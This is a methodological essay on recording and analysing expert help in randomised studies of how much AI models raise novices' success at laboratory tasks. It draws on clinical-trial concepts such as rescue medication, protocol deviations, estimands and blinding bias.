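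Some researchers turn the hint log into a score. Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger found that they could predict students' results on a state test better if they considered how much help the students had needed in ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, as well as whether their first answers were right. Other work on the same tutor uses partial credit. A student gets full marks for a correct answer without help, loses marks for each hint or extra attempt, and gets little or nothing if the final hint supplied the answer.

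Partial credit uses more of the data than pass/fail scoring, but someone has to set the penalty for each hint. If every hint deducts a quarter of a mark, a student who takes two trivial hints gets the same half mark as one who takes two decisive hints. ASSISTments researchers can check their penalties against a later test that students take without help. Uplift studies usually can't, because the assisted attempt is the only one. It is safer to publish the raw log, so that readers can see how much a score depends on the penalties.

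Partial credit for the quality of a result is separate from whether the participant had help. Bevan's sample report gives a "goal achievement" score, which deducts points for missing or misplaced details, beside the unassisted completion rate. One participant completed the meeting task unaided but scored 60% for goal achievement. A single score that combined errors with help would not show whether a participant lost points for making errors or for receiving help.

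### Rescue medication and protocol deviations

Researchers running a drug trial decide before it begins when patients will get rescue treatment. A diabetes trial may compare a new drug with a placebo for six months, and doctors can't leave a patient's blood sugar dangerously high for that long. The protocol therefore sets a blood sugar level above which the patient gets an additional drug. That level often falls later in the trial, because the assigned treatment has had more time to work.

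When a patient receives a rescue drug, staff record its name, dose, start and stop dates, and the reason for giving it in the case report form, the trial's standard record for that patient. Statisticians can then find the patient's last result before rescue, compare how many patients in each arm needed rescue, or measure how long patients went without it. A form with only a yes-or-no box for rescue would allow only the comparison between arms.

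Protocol deviations go in a different record. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose guidelines drug regulators around the world use, defines a deviation as any departure from the design or procedures in the protocol. Under ICH E3, its guideline on trial reports, sponsors should describe the important deviations and list the patients concerned. One of its examples is a patient who received a treatment that the protocol excluded. Under ICH E6(R3), the 2025 revision of its guideline on running trials, investigators should document deviations and explain the important ones. The FDA used the same definition in its December 2024 draft guidance, and defined important deviations as those that could significantly affect the reliability of the data or a participant's rights, safety or well-being.

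A doctor who gives a planned rescue is following the protocol, so the rescue is not a deviation. Deviations are mistakes in applying the rule, such as giving the rescue drug to a patient who has not reached the threshold or withholding it from one who has. Both mistakes are detectable only if the protocol states the threshold and the form records the reason.

The two laboratory trials fall on opposite sides of this distinction. The Los Alamos design allowed experts to offer help, so a perfect log of deviations could have been empty no matter how often they helped. The Active Site protocol ruled out technical instruction, so a single hint would have been a deviation. Letting slower participants move past the warm-up was not a deviation, because the researchers had amended the protocol and an ethics board had approved the amendments. If staff had let someone move on at day 6 without the required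 result, they would have needed to log it.

Hong and colleagues list protocol deviations among the intercurrent events in their analysis plan and report one kind in detail. In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants said they had occasionally used AI tools for help with the study, and excluding these four did not change any conclusion. That check was possible only because someone had asked the participants. Similarly, if a staff member gave a forbidden hint, only that person or the participant could report it.

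### Which details recur

These fields record much the same details about help, though for different reasons. The table compares those details with what the two laboratory trials published.

| Detail | Where it is routine | Los Alamos and Active Site |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Drug trials give a reason for each rescue | Los Alamos published its general rule for offering help, but no individual cases |
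| Time | Drug trials give dates, and tutoring programs log the moment of each hint | Neither published times for staff help |
| Stage | Usability testers record the task or subtask | Both recorded how far participants got, but not the stage at which staff helped them |
| Who helped | Drug trials can trace entries to the staff who made them | Los Alamos refers only to a subject-matter expert |
| What the helper gave | Usability testers record the type or level, and drug trials the drug and dose | Los Alamos gives one example, help with writing a prompt |
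| Who asked | Tutoring programs log students' requests | Los Alamos offered help after participants said they were stuck, but published no list of requests |
| Arm | All randomised trials record it | Both recorded it |
| Result | All three fields record it | Both recorded it |

Uplift researchers already record the details that any trial needs, some of them very thoroughly. Active Site's database held attendance, surveys and task outcomes, and the team kept participants' laboratory notebooks. Monitoring software tracked participants' use of AI models and websites, including which window was active and for how long. The methods section of Active Site's paper describes no similar log of contact with staff. Romero-Severson and colleagues could have shown who had help by adding one column to their published results table.

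A timed log of staff help would be especially useful alongside chat records like Active Site's. Suppose an expert tells a participant in the AI arm to use a different material. If the model had recommended that material an hour earlier and the participant had ignored it, the expert only repeated the model's advice. If the model had recommended the wrong material, the expert corrected the failure that the study was meant to measure. The entry "one hint, day 12" would fit both cases, so reviewers would need the time and content of the hint to tell them apart.

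Automatic timing is already common in AI studies outside the laboratory. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised experiment, used a timer built into the design software that also sent time-stamped entries to a separate database, so that researchers could check one against the other. Trained moderators followed a script, helped participants with troubleshooting and stopped the timer once they had verified the finished design. The outcome was time, and talking to a moderator uses up minutes, while the advice may save many more. The total time alone can't show which effect was larger.

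The record of each act of help should include the participant's study arm, but the person writing the entry doesn't have to know it. If the entry includes the participant's code, an analyst can add the arm later from the randomisation list.

### Help that escapes the record

Careful observers can log the same act differently, partly because the published definitions conflict. Suppose a participant misreads a task and a staff member explains what it requires. Under the 2010 template for health records, staff may clarify the task and the participant can still score a success. Under NIST's guidance on voting machines, the explanation is an instructional assist, which the tester counts and reports. In the test of the transport website, it is level 1 assistance, so the participant no longer counts as having finished alone. An uplift study that reports "unaided" completions without defining the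 term could be using any of these definitions.

Some definitions are hard to apply even within one study. *Cardiomeds, an mHealth App for Self-Management to Support Swiss Patients* reports that half of its ten participants needed help with at least one task. It defines partial completion as finishing with difficulty that "could have been solved" with an instructor's help in five minutes or less. Two observers could easily disagree about whether a difficulty fits that definition, or whether the definition requires the instructor to have helped.

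A second observer makes such disagreements visible. NIST asks testers to state who scored the data and whether anyone else reviewed the scores. The 2010 template also splits the work between an administrator in the room and a data logger watching from another room. This is useful during a rescue, when the person helping is too busy to take notes and may later remember a long explanation as a brief one.

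An observer can help without realizing it, by nodding, frowning, glancing at the correct shelf or stepping closer just before a mistake. Reassurance is hard to classify because "you're doing fine" both comforts a discouraged novice and tells them that their method is sound. Dumas and Loring warn that a moderator's remarks can change what participants think of the product, and suggest neutral wording, such as telling people not to blame themselves if time runs out. Even a question that contains no information about the task, such as "Why did you choose that one?", may send a participant back to check the choice. According to *Talking About Thinking Aloud* (2023), researchers widely report that intervening in a session changes what people do and compromises the test, although the practice remains popular.

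Recordings can reveal some struggles that participants don't report. In *An Audio Personal Health Library of Clinic Visit Recordings for Patients*, researchers noted whether each person completed a task alone, with the facilitator's help or not at all. They then reviewed the recordings and marked every moment when someone was struggling, even if the person had not said so. In a randomised study, marking struggles as well as help also shows whether staff were equally likely to help struggling participants in each arm. If staff helped ten times in each arm, but the control participants struggled forty times and the AI users twenty, staff helped the AI users at twice the rate per struggle. A log of help alone would miss this difference.

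Coders have to judge when a silent person is struggling, but Romero-Severson and colleagues advise observers to document what people do, such as which prompts they write, rather than infer what they think or feel. Coders could follow this advice by marking visible events, like a repeated step or a long pause, but a pause may mean confusion or just careful reading. Cameras also miss things in a working laboratory, where people turn their backs and several conversations overlap.

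## Stating what is estimated when help was given

Researchers have to decide how to count a success that came after staff help, even when they have a complete log of that help. In the example of 200 novices, the AI arm led by 10 percentage points if every finish counted and by 14 if rescued finishes counted as failures. Both figures are correct, but they estimate different quantities, so researchers have to state which one they are estimating.

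Drug regulators agreed on a way to state what a trial estimates in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1). The American edition is FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024) give a short guide to this approach in *The estimands framework* and report that regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada and China, among others, now require drug companies to include estimands in their applications.

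The need to state what is being estimated arose from arguments in which drug companies and regulators misunderstood each other. EFSPI (2025), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, gives the example of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin. The company and the FDA discussed "missing data" without recognising that some of the data were not missing, and the meaning of "intention to treat" had become unclear.

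### What an estimand specifies

An estimand describes the effect researchers want to know, an estimator is the statistical method they use to calculate it, and an estimate is the number they get. The FDA wants researchers to settle the estimand first, then choose data and a method to suit it. Kahan and colleagues list five attributes an estimand needs. The Active Site trial is a convenient example because Hong and colleagues based their analysis plan on E9(R1) and cite the guide by Kahan and colleagues.

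| Attribute | What it specifies | Active Site's primary estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The people the result is about | Adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques |
| Treatment conditions | What the study compares | AI models plus the internet, against the internet alone |
| Endpoint | The outcome for each person | Success at all three core tasks |
| Summary measure | How to compare the arms | Difference in the proportion who succeed |
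| Handling of intercurrent events | How events after the start count | Outcomes count regardless of discontinuation, withdrawal or protocol deviations |

Each attribute of the estimand affects the result. Hong and colleagues lead with a risk ratio of 0.79, but their estimand uses the difference in proportions as its summary measure. The control arm was ahead by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points in favour of the control arm to 6.9 points in favour of the AI arm. The interval for the ratio extended to 2.6, and multiplying the success rate by 2.6 sounds like a much larger effect than adding 6.9 points.

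Researchers can also define some events as part of the treatment conditions. In the FDA's example, a drug is added to a background therapy "dosed as required", so a change in the background dose is part of the treatment and needs no further rule. The Active Site rule that let everyone past the warm-up after ten days can likewise be read as one of the conditions under which both arms worked.

### Missing data and intercurrent events

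A patient who stops taking a drug but attends the final appointment has had an intercurrent event and has complete data, whereas a patient who takes every pill but misses the appointment has missing data and no intercurrent event. Researchers decide how to count the first patient when they define the estimand, but they have to make an assumption about the second patient's missing measurement.

Uplift studies, too, have both results that are hard to interpret and results that are missing. If an expert helps a stuck participant restart and the participant then finishes, the result is recorded, but it is unclear how to interpret it. The result is missing if a participant finishes alone and the laboratory loses the sample, even though its meaning would have been clear.

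The FDA defines missing data as data that would be meaningful for a particular estimand but that nobody collected. The same uncollected data can therefore count as missing for one estimand and not for another. Suppose staff stop recording a participant's progress after a rescue. Researchers who want every participant's final outcome need the later results, while those who want to know what would have happened without the rescue would not have used them directly.

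Reasons for leaving are worth recording because they can change which of the two categories a case belongs in. A drug trial may list a patient as lost to follow-up when the patient stopped because the drug wasn't working. A novice who stops coming to the laboratory may have found a job, or may have given up after being stuck for two weeks.

If experimenters don't log a hint, the record includes the participant's outcome but omits the intercurrent event, which is the hint itself. The FDA asks researchers to collect data on the occurrence and timing of these events and to report their number and timing in each arm.

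### Strategies that use observed results

E9(R1) sets out five strategies for dealing with an intercurrent event. With rescue as the event, they lead to five questions about AI access:

| Strategy | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How much does AI change success when staff rescue people as they did in the study? | Everyone's final outcome, including after rescue |
| Composite | How much does AI change the chance of succeeding without a rescue? | Final outcomes and a record of who had a rescue |
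| While on treatment | How much does AI change the progress people make before any rescue? | Progress up to the time of each rescue |
| Hypothetical | How much would AI change success if there were no rescues? | Results unaffected by rescue, and assumptions about the rest |
| Principal stratum | How much does AI help people who would not need rescue in either arm? | Outcomes, rescue records, and assumptions about who would have needed rescue in the other arm |

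Kahan and colleagues point out that a randomised trial with no missing data can answer the first three questions with few assumptions. Most objections to those strategies are about what the answers mean.

Under a treatment policy strategy, rescues count as part of what each arm received. A study with an expert on call would compare AI plus the expert with the internet plus the expert. Kahan and colleagues caution that this reflects ordinary use only if the event, here a rescue, also happens in ordinary use, and they advise against offering a rescue treatment in a trial if patients couldn't get it elsewhere. The strategy would suit a study of AI in teaching, because a student in a supervised laboratory does have someone to ask, but it is a poor fit for a biosecurity study of isolated novices. The FDA suggests reporting, alongside the main result, the share of patients in each arm who used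 extra medication, and an uplift study could report rescue rates for the same purpose.

Counting a rescue as a failure is a composite strategy, because the outcome combines finishing the task with not needing a rescue. This is often sensible, since needing an expert shows that the assigned tools were not enough at that moment. But the result depends on how long staff wait before stepping in. If they step in after ten minutes, some people who would have solved the problem in an hour are counted as failures.

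Kahan and colleagues also consider composite outcomes unsuitable for events that can happen in only one arm, because success would then mean something different in each arm. For example, only participants in the AI arm can get help with writing a prompt. If researchers counted that help as a failure but ignored help with web searches, they would hold the AI arm to a stricter standard.

Researchers can use different strategies for different types of staff help. Kahan and colleagues want a strategy for each type of event, and the FDA lets researchers distinguish events by reason, size or timing. A study could therefore score a finish as a success if staff had repaired a machine, but as a failure if it followed a guided restart. To do this, the study must log repairs and guided restarts separately.

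A while-on-treatment strategy uses the state a participant had reached before the rescue. If the outcome is whether someone finished, this gives the same figures as the composite strategy, because both count only people who finish before any rescue as successes. The strategies differ when researchers measure progress, such as the number of stages passed.

Rescues happen at different times, which can bias the comparison between arms. Kahan and colleagues describe an asthma trial in which breathing gets worse over time whatever the treatment. If patients on the drug stop early more often, their last measurements come from earlier, healthier weeks, so the drug looks effective even if it does nothing. In laboratory work, people usually get further with time, so the bias favors the arm that is rescued later. If staff rescued control participants on day 2 and AI users on day 20, the AI arm would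 be ahead partly because it had 18 more days to work. The FDA therefore recommends reporting when such events happened in each arm.

### Strategies that need unobserved results

A hypothetical strategy concerns what a rescued participant would have achieved without the rescue, an outcome that nobody observed. This is often the most relevant outcome for misuse research, since someone working alone would have no expert to restart them.

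"Without the rescue" can mean that no rescue was available, so the participant stayed stuck and had to keep trying, or that the participant never needed one. The FDA warns about this confusion in drug trials. A participant who never meets the obstacle will do better than one left to face it alone. Kahan and colleagues ask researchers to state how the event would have been avoided. In uplift studies, researchers can easily answer that no expert would have been in the room.

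Estimating the result is harder than defining the scenario. Statisticians usually set aside what happened after the rescue and predict a replacement from the participant's earlier results and other participants' results. The prediction depends on assumptions that the study's own data can't test. People who needed a rescue had, almost by definition, got into more trouble than those who didn't, so the other participants' results may be a poor guide to how they would have done without it.

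The principal stratum strategy changes the population instead. With two arms, there are four groups of people:

- those who would need rescue in neither arm,
- those who would need it in both,
- those who would need it only without AI,
- those who would need it only with AI.

A study could estimate uplift only for people who would not need rescue in either arm, but researchers can't identify them because each participant works in only one arm. Comparing the participants who didn't need rescue in each arm would not answer the same question, because those in the AI arm include people who managed only because they had AI, while those in the control arm all managed without it. The FDA considers such a comparison very difficult to justify.

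Events unrelated to the assigned arm are an exception. Kahan and colleagues discuss FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some patients had their operations cancelled after randomisation. A surgeon would be unlikely to cancel an operation because of the planned method of giving fluids, so the researchers could leave those patients out. A rescue after a power cut might be similar, but a rescue because someone is stuck is not, because AI is supposed to affect how often people get stuck.

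The principal stratum is also of little use when the outcome is completion. If staff rescue everyone who can't continue, the people who would never need rescue are mostly people who would finish in either arm, and AI can't raise their completion rate. It could make them faster or improve their work, but the people who would get stuck without AI matter more for judging misuse.

### Two answers from one diabetes trial

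Aroda, Rosenstock and colleagues (2019) reported two estimands in *PIONEER 1*. They randomly assigned 703 people with type 2 diabetes to a placebo or one of three daily doses of semaglutide tablets. The main outcome was the change in HbA1c after 26 weeks. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. The participants' average HbA1c at the start was 8.0%.

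The treatment policy estimand was the difference from placebo regardless of whether patients stopped the tablets or took rescue medication. The hypothetical estimand, which the researchers called the "trial product" estimand, was what that difference would have been if everyone had kept taking the tablets and nobody had taken rescue medication.

| Daily dose | Treatment policy: HbA1c compared with placebo | Hypothetical: HbA1c compared with placebo |
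|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | −0.6 points | −0.7 points |
| 7 mg | −0.9 points | −1.2 points |
| 14 mg | −1.1 points | −1.4 points |

At the highest dose, the treatment policy effect is about a fifth smaller than the hypothetical one. Rescue can explain some of the gap, because extra medication lowers blood sugar in the placebo group, bringing it closer to the level in the semaglutide groups. But the estimands also differ in how they treat people who stopped taking the tablets. Those people lose the benefit of the drug, which also shrinks the treatment policy effect, so we can't tell from the two columns how much of the gap is due to rescue.

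Both columns are useful. A health service deciding whether to pay for semaglutide needs to know what happens when some patients stop taking it and others add a second drug. A patient who expects to keep taking it and wants to know what the drug itself does may care more about the hypothetical effect. If Aroda and colleagues had published only one column, without its definition, readers could easily have mistaken it for the other.

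### The disagreement over hypothetical estimands

Regulators and statisticians disagree about how much to rely on results like those in the right-hand column. They argue about whether anyone needs to know what would happen in the imagined situation, and whether a trial can estimate it reliably.

The FDA considers some hypothetical scenarios more relevant than others. It says it may be important to ask what the outcome would have been if rescue medication had not been available, especially when doctors had to offer rescue for ethical reasons. It doubts the relevance of asking what would have happened if patients who stopped because of a bad reaction had continued, because being unable to tolerate a drug may itself be a sign that the drug has failed. The hypothetical estimand in PIONEER 1 assumes both that nobody took rescue medication, which is the easier assumption to defend, and that nobody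 stopped the tablets for any reason.

Estimating a hypothetical effect reliably is the more serious problem. If the FDA and a company can't agree on a reliable method, the FDA may prefer a treatment policy estimand, even when doctors would find the hypothetical one more useful. The FDA still recommends presenting the hypothetical estimate as well, with its limitations.

Kahan and colleagues accept a similar compromise in FLO-ELA. Some patients in the usual-care group might receive the heart monitoring that the trial was testing, although ordinary hospitals didn't use it. A hypothetical strategy fitted that problem best, but the researchers chose a treatment policy strategy because they expected only a handful of cases, so the simpler analysis would give nearly the same answer. That reasoning would also apply to an uplift study with two or three rescues among several hundred people, but hardly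 to one in which staff rescued most of the control arm.

Other statisticians worry more about reliable answers to the wrong question. Keene, Wright and colleagues (2021) make this case about intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis in *Why ITT analysis is not always the answer*. E9(R1) also leaves open whether an ITT effect is always the most relevant one for decisions.

Some researchers estimate hypothetical effects without saying so. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial of the asthma drug dupilumab whose analysis was labelled "intention to treat". The trial's researchers treated measurements taken after rescue, or after patients stopped the drug, as missing. Their statistical model then implicitly filled in what those measurements would have been if the patients had continued without rescue. A reader who trusted the label would have thought the result included outcomes after rescue.

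The framework still causes difficulties in practice. Six years after ICH adopted it, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, December 2025) listed topics that needed clarification. Fletcher, Wright and colleagues compiled the list on behalf of a working group sponsored by the drug industry.

The objection about relevance is weak for uplift studies, because a novice with no expert to call is realistic and often the person the researchers are worried about. The objection about reliability is as strong as in medicine. But uplift researchers, unlike diabetes researchers, can safely leave a participant stuck when the laboratory task is harmless. By withholding technical help, they can observe the outcome that a hypothetical strategy would have to predict.

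### The estimands at Active Site

Hong and colleagues withheld help, and they applied a treatment policy strategy to the intercurrent events they expected: discontinuation, withdrawal and protocol deviations. E9(R1) classifies withdrawal from a study as a cause of missing data, not as an intercurrent event. The difference matters less in a laboratory than in a clinic. Doctors can still measure the blood sugar of someone who has stopped taking a drug, but a participant who has left the laboratory produces nothing more to assess. Participants who had not succeeded by the time they left counted as failures in the trial.

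The results for growing cells show the strategy's effect. Twenty-five participants left early or attended too few sessions to qualify for the per-protocol analysis. The AI arm had 53 successes among all its participants and 51 among those who qualified, and the control arm had 42 and 40. So two people in each arm succeeded despite leaving or missing sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted all four successes in the main analysis. Under a composite strategy that scored poor attendance as failure, those four would have counted as failures.

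The listed events don't include staff help. A forbidden hint would presumably have been classed as a protocol deviation, so a success after it would still have counted. The paper gives no strategy for permitted help, such as repairs and safety corrections, but the primary analysis counts every success, so it includes those cases by default. It also keeps the four control participants who admitted to occasional AI use in the control arm.

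Hong and colleagues used a hypothetical strategy for the time people took to succeed, an exploratory outcome. They applied it by right-censoring, where the analysis follows each person until the intercurrent event and then stops counting them among those who might still succeed. This assumes that people who left would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those who stayed, which is optimistic if people left because they were failing.

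The finding that the AI arm succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier depends on this assumption. The six-day difference is probably not badly wrong, because any optimism may affect both arms about equally: 13 people in the AI arm and 12 in the control arm fell outside the per-protocol group. But their reasons for falling outside it may have differed between the arms.

Taken literally, the plan would have treated a forbidden hint differently in the primary analysis and the analysis of time. If a participant got a hint on day 12 and succeeded on day 15, the primary analysis would have counted a success, while the analysis of time would have included the participant only up to day 12 and recorded no success. Both treatments are acceptable because the analyses have different estimands, but readers would need to know about the hint to understand why the results differed.

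### Reading the Los Alamos counts

Romero-Severson and colleagues didn't define an estimand, which is understandable because they were running a ten-person pilot and doubt the value of formal hypothesis tests. Their published results can still be matched to the five strategies, with the guided restart as the intercurrent event.

| Strategy | Closest published result | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
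| Treatment policy | Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Composite | Completed at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| While on treatment | Average number of days passed at the first attempt | 1.2 of 3 | 2.2 of 3 |
| Hypothetical | None for two attempts without guidance | – | – |
| Principal stratum | None | – | – |

The treatment policy figures count every completion, whether or not the novice had help, so they can be calculated without a log of help. They describe what novices achieved with an expert available, and the gap is 20 percentage points.

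The composite gap is 40 points, but it does not exactly match a composite strategy that covers all expert help. That strategy would count anyone who finished after a hint as a failure, and hints during first attempts were not logged. The averages for days passed have the same problem. An AI user credited with three days may have passed only the first before an expert stepped in, and a while-on-treatment strategy would count only that one.

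The composite figures are also harsh on people who failed once, because scoring the guidance as a failure removes their second chance as well.

Whether the trial provides anything close to a hypothetical result depends on the scenario. First-attempt completions reasonably approximate a single attempt with no expert available, apart from the effect of the hints. A determined person would be more likely to try twice, but the trial has no figure for two attempts without an expert because participants received guidance on their second attempts.

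No published figure estimates the effect in the principal stratum either. One control and three AI users avoided a guided restart, and all four completed the task. Comparing them would give 100% completion in each arm, but the control, who managed without the model, is probably a different sort of novice from at least some of the AI users.

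## How staff help biases measured uplift

Whether staff help biases an uplift result depends on which effect the researchers want to estimate. *RoB 2*, the paper behind a widely used tool for judging randomised trials, defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large trial without flaws would show. That effect would be different for novices with an expert on call than for novices with nobody to ask. The effect for novices with nobody to ask, called unaided uplift, is what the hypothetical strategy is meant to estimate and is usually what matters for misuse.

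| How help enters the result | Compared with unaided uplift | Compared with uplift when an expert is on call (treatment policy) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal help, but controls get stuck more often | Too low | No bias | Arithmetic, which fits the Los Alamos results |
| Staff favour one arm | Too high or too low | Biased, if experts outside a study would not do the same | Analogy with clinical trials |
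| Help with prompts in the AI arm only | Too high | Too high, unless the coach is meant to be part of the treatment | Data on how far users fall short of models, but none on coaching itself |
| Comparing only people who reached a stage | Too high or too low | Too high or too low | Arithmetic, with an example from Los Alamos |
| Help that gets nearly everyone to the end | Too low | No bias, but little room for a difference | Arithmetic, with an example from Los Alamos |
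| Help past a stage that stops nearly everyone | Difference too high | No bias | Arithmetic |
| Learning from an earlier hint | Depends on who had the hint | No bias | Reasoning only |

### Equal rules and unequal need

Staff help can shrink measured uplift even when staff treat both arms alike. Suppose they help everyone who gets stuck, and half of those helped go on to finish. In the example of 200 novices, 30 in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm would have finished alone. Help adds 35 finishes to the AI arm, half of the 70 people stuck there, and 40 to the control arm, half of the 80 stuck there. The completion rates become 65% and 60%, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5 and the risk ratio from 1.5 to about 1.1.

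The general rule is short. If a proportion *p* of an arm would finish alone, and a share *r* of the rest finish after help, the arm's completion rate is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the control arm's rate from the AI arm's gives

measured gap = (1 − *r*) × unaided gap.

The Los Alamos results fit this rule, since half of the second attempts in each arm succeeded and the gap halved. However, those participants got a fresh try as well as an expert's guidance. If AI access made people worse at a task, equal help would also shrink the gap towards zero, which would hide part of the harm and make measured uplift too high.

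This assumes that help works equally well in both arms, but it may not. AI may get users past the easy obstacles, leaving only the hard ones for staff. If help then worked for 30% of stuck AI users and 50% of stuck controls, the success rates would be 51% and 60%, and the model would appear to lower success. Help could also work better for AI users, because they can type the expert's hint into the model and get a page of detailed instructions, while controls have to work out the details from search results. If help worked for 70% of stuck AI users and still 50% of stuck controls, the gap would be 19 points, nearly twice the unaided gap. Neither laboratory trial provides the data needed to tell which case is more realistic.

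The composite strategy counts rescued finishes as failures. It recovers the unaided gap only if none of the rescued participants would have finished alone. Slower participants are more likely to be rescued too early. For example, if 30 AI users and 20 controls would have finished unaided, but staff step in early with 3 of those AI users and 6 of those controls, the composite result is 27 against 14. That gap of 13 points overstates the unaided gap of 10. Controls were slower in the Active Site warm-up, but applying that finding to early rescues is an extrapolation because staff there did not rescue people.

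### When staff know who has AI

Participants in an uplift study know whether they have an AI model. Paskov and colleagues report that blinding them is often infeasible because using the model is an explicit and central part of the work. At best, they report, researchers can blind the people who assess or analyse the results. Staff who help participants in person will usually also know which arm each participant is in, and may unintentionally treat the two arms differently.

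It is hard to predict which arm staff will favour. An expert may feel sorry for participants struggling with only a search engine and give them more help than the chatbot group. An expert who hopes to show that AI matters may do the opposite. Metapsy's *Deviations from intended interventions*, a guide for reviewers of psychotherapy trials, describes biases in both directions. Patients in those trials also know which treatment they are getting. Those on a waiting list look for therapy elsewhere, which narrows the gap between arms, while those in the therapy group may get easier access to antidepressants, which widens it.

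Uplift researchers have published no measurements of this bias, so the evidence comes from medicine, where it is strongest for people who assess outcomes. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. When the outcome was a subjective yes-or-no judgement, the unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average. (The odds are successes divided by failures.) If both arms of an uplift study had a true success rate of 20%, a bias of that size would make the AI arm's rate look like 28%.

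The assessors produced this bias by misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients. In a trial the size of Active Site's, 3% would be about five participants, and only nine participants in that trial completed all three core tasks. Active Site therefore had good reason to blind its assessors.

Later reviews give smaller or conflicting estimates. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials, and found that unblinded assessment exaggerated effects by 14%. In the same example, that would turn 20% into about 22.5%. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses, and found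 no average effect of blinding. For unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where a ratio below 1 would mean that the unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit.

Part of the disagreement may come from mixing different kinds of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of earlier work, also found no effect of unblinded assessment when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes, but a clear effect for subjective outcomes alone. Mixing outcomes doesn't explain the result from Moustgaard and colleagues, who looked at subjective outcomes and found that the degree of subjectivity had no clear effect. Comparisons within trials are more convincing because the blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients, whereas blinded and unblinded trials can differ in many other ways.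 But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and some of those may be atypical. In a well-known multiple sclerosis trial, only the unblinded neurologists saw a benefit, and Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues caution against assuming that other trials are as badly affected.

An assessor only scores the work, but an expert who helps a stuck participant can change the work itself, much as a doctor or nurse can change what happens to a patient. Evidence on the bias caused by unblinded carers is limited. In the 13 meta-analyses where blinded patients or observers judged the outcome, so that only the carers' behaviour could cause bias, Moustgaard and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.97 for unblinded carers. The interval ran from 0.64, a large exaggeration, to 1.45, a large understatement. Pitre and colleagues estimated 0.92, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.07, and rated the certainty as low.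 They found no study that had compared blinded and unblinded carers within the same trial.

Evidence from medicine doesn't show that unblinded helpers distort results, but it is far from ruling that out. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep using blinding until someone replicates their study. Uplift studies are probably more vulnerable to this bias than drug trials, because a nurse's extra attention rarely cures an infection, while one sentence from an expert can get a novice past a laboratory stage.

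Participants can also make help unequal if one arm asks for more of it. Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, reviewed 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to blinded and unblinded versions of the same comparison. Control patients who knew they were not getting the treatment were 1.55 times as likely to use other treatments, such as rescue medication, as controls who didn't know. The confidence interval (0.99 to 2.43) just includes no difference, and all the trials tested complementary medicine, mostly acupuncture. The same could happen in a laboratory. Control participants who know that others have an AI model may be quicker to tell the expert that they are stuck. If the expert helps whoever says so, as at Los Alamos, the control arm would then get more help.

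Objective measurements protect against biased scoring but not against biased help. In the 2014 review, unblinded patients exaggerated the effect on self-reported symptoms by 0.56 standard deviations, while the two trials that also used observers' assessments showed no sign of exaggeration in the observers' assessments. But if a participant produces a protein only because an expert corrected their method, a machine will correctly detect the protein, and the trial will record a success that the participant would not have had alone.

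The review *Blinding in Clinical Trials* argues that no analysis can reliably correct such bias afterwards. A log of who received help at least lets readers see how large the bias could be.

### Help with prompting

When an expert helps participants in the AI arm write prompts, the measured gap between the arms is the sum of what the model adds to internet access and what the expert's help adds to the model. If controls get no equivalent help with their searches, evaluators cannot use the data to separate these two effects.

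Some researchers would see this as a strength, because a study of today's novices can be out of date within a year. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who has never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another interviewee said people often confuse two questions: how well people use AI for a task now, and how well they would perform in a few years if a developer released the model and users became much better with it. The second question arguably matters more for a decision about release, which developers can't always reverse, and a coached novice might be a cheap stand-in for a skilled user.

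Staff who help a participant act as a coach, which a novice working alone would not have, and the coach's contribution to measured uplift could be very large. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) asked 1,298 people to assess medical scenarios, some with the help of a language model and others with whatever sources they preferred. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users often left out details that the model needed, so a staff member who reminded them to describe all the symptoms might have turned a finding of no uplift into a finding of very large uplift. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are long out of date, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

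Staff help sometimes has less room to raise scores. Models alone identified the right kind of care to seek in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%. In biology, Zhang also found that models often did better alone than with novices using them. This shortfall is well documented in studies of people using AI, but none of these studies tested how much of it a human coach would recover.

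The kind of help given in the Los Alamos study is a poor substitute for skill with chatbots, even if the goal is to measure uplift for skilled users, because the helper was an expert in the subject. An expert already knows roughly what the answer should be, so they know which question to ask, and their prompt can contain part of the diagnosis. Someone who has used chatbots for six months knows how to upload a photograph or ask the model to check its work, but doesn't know which of ten laboratory steps went wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues tried to limit the helper's influence by not explicitly leading people to the next step, which probably reduced the problem without removing it. Training participants before the study begins, as Active Site did, improves their general skill without giving them an expert's view of their particular mistake.

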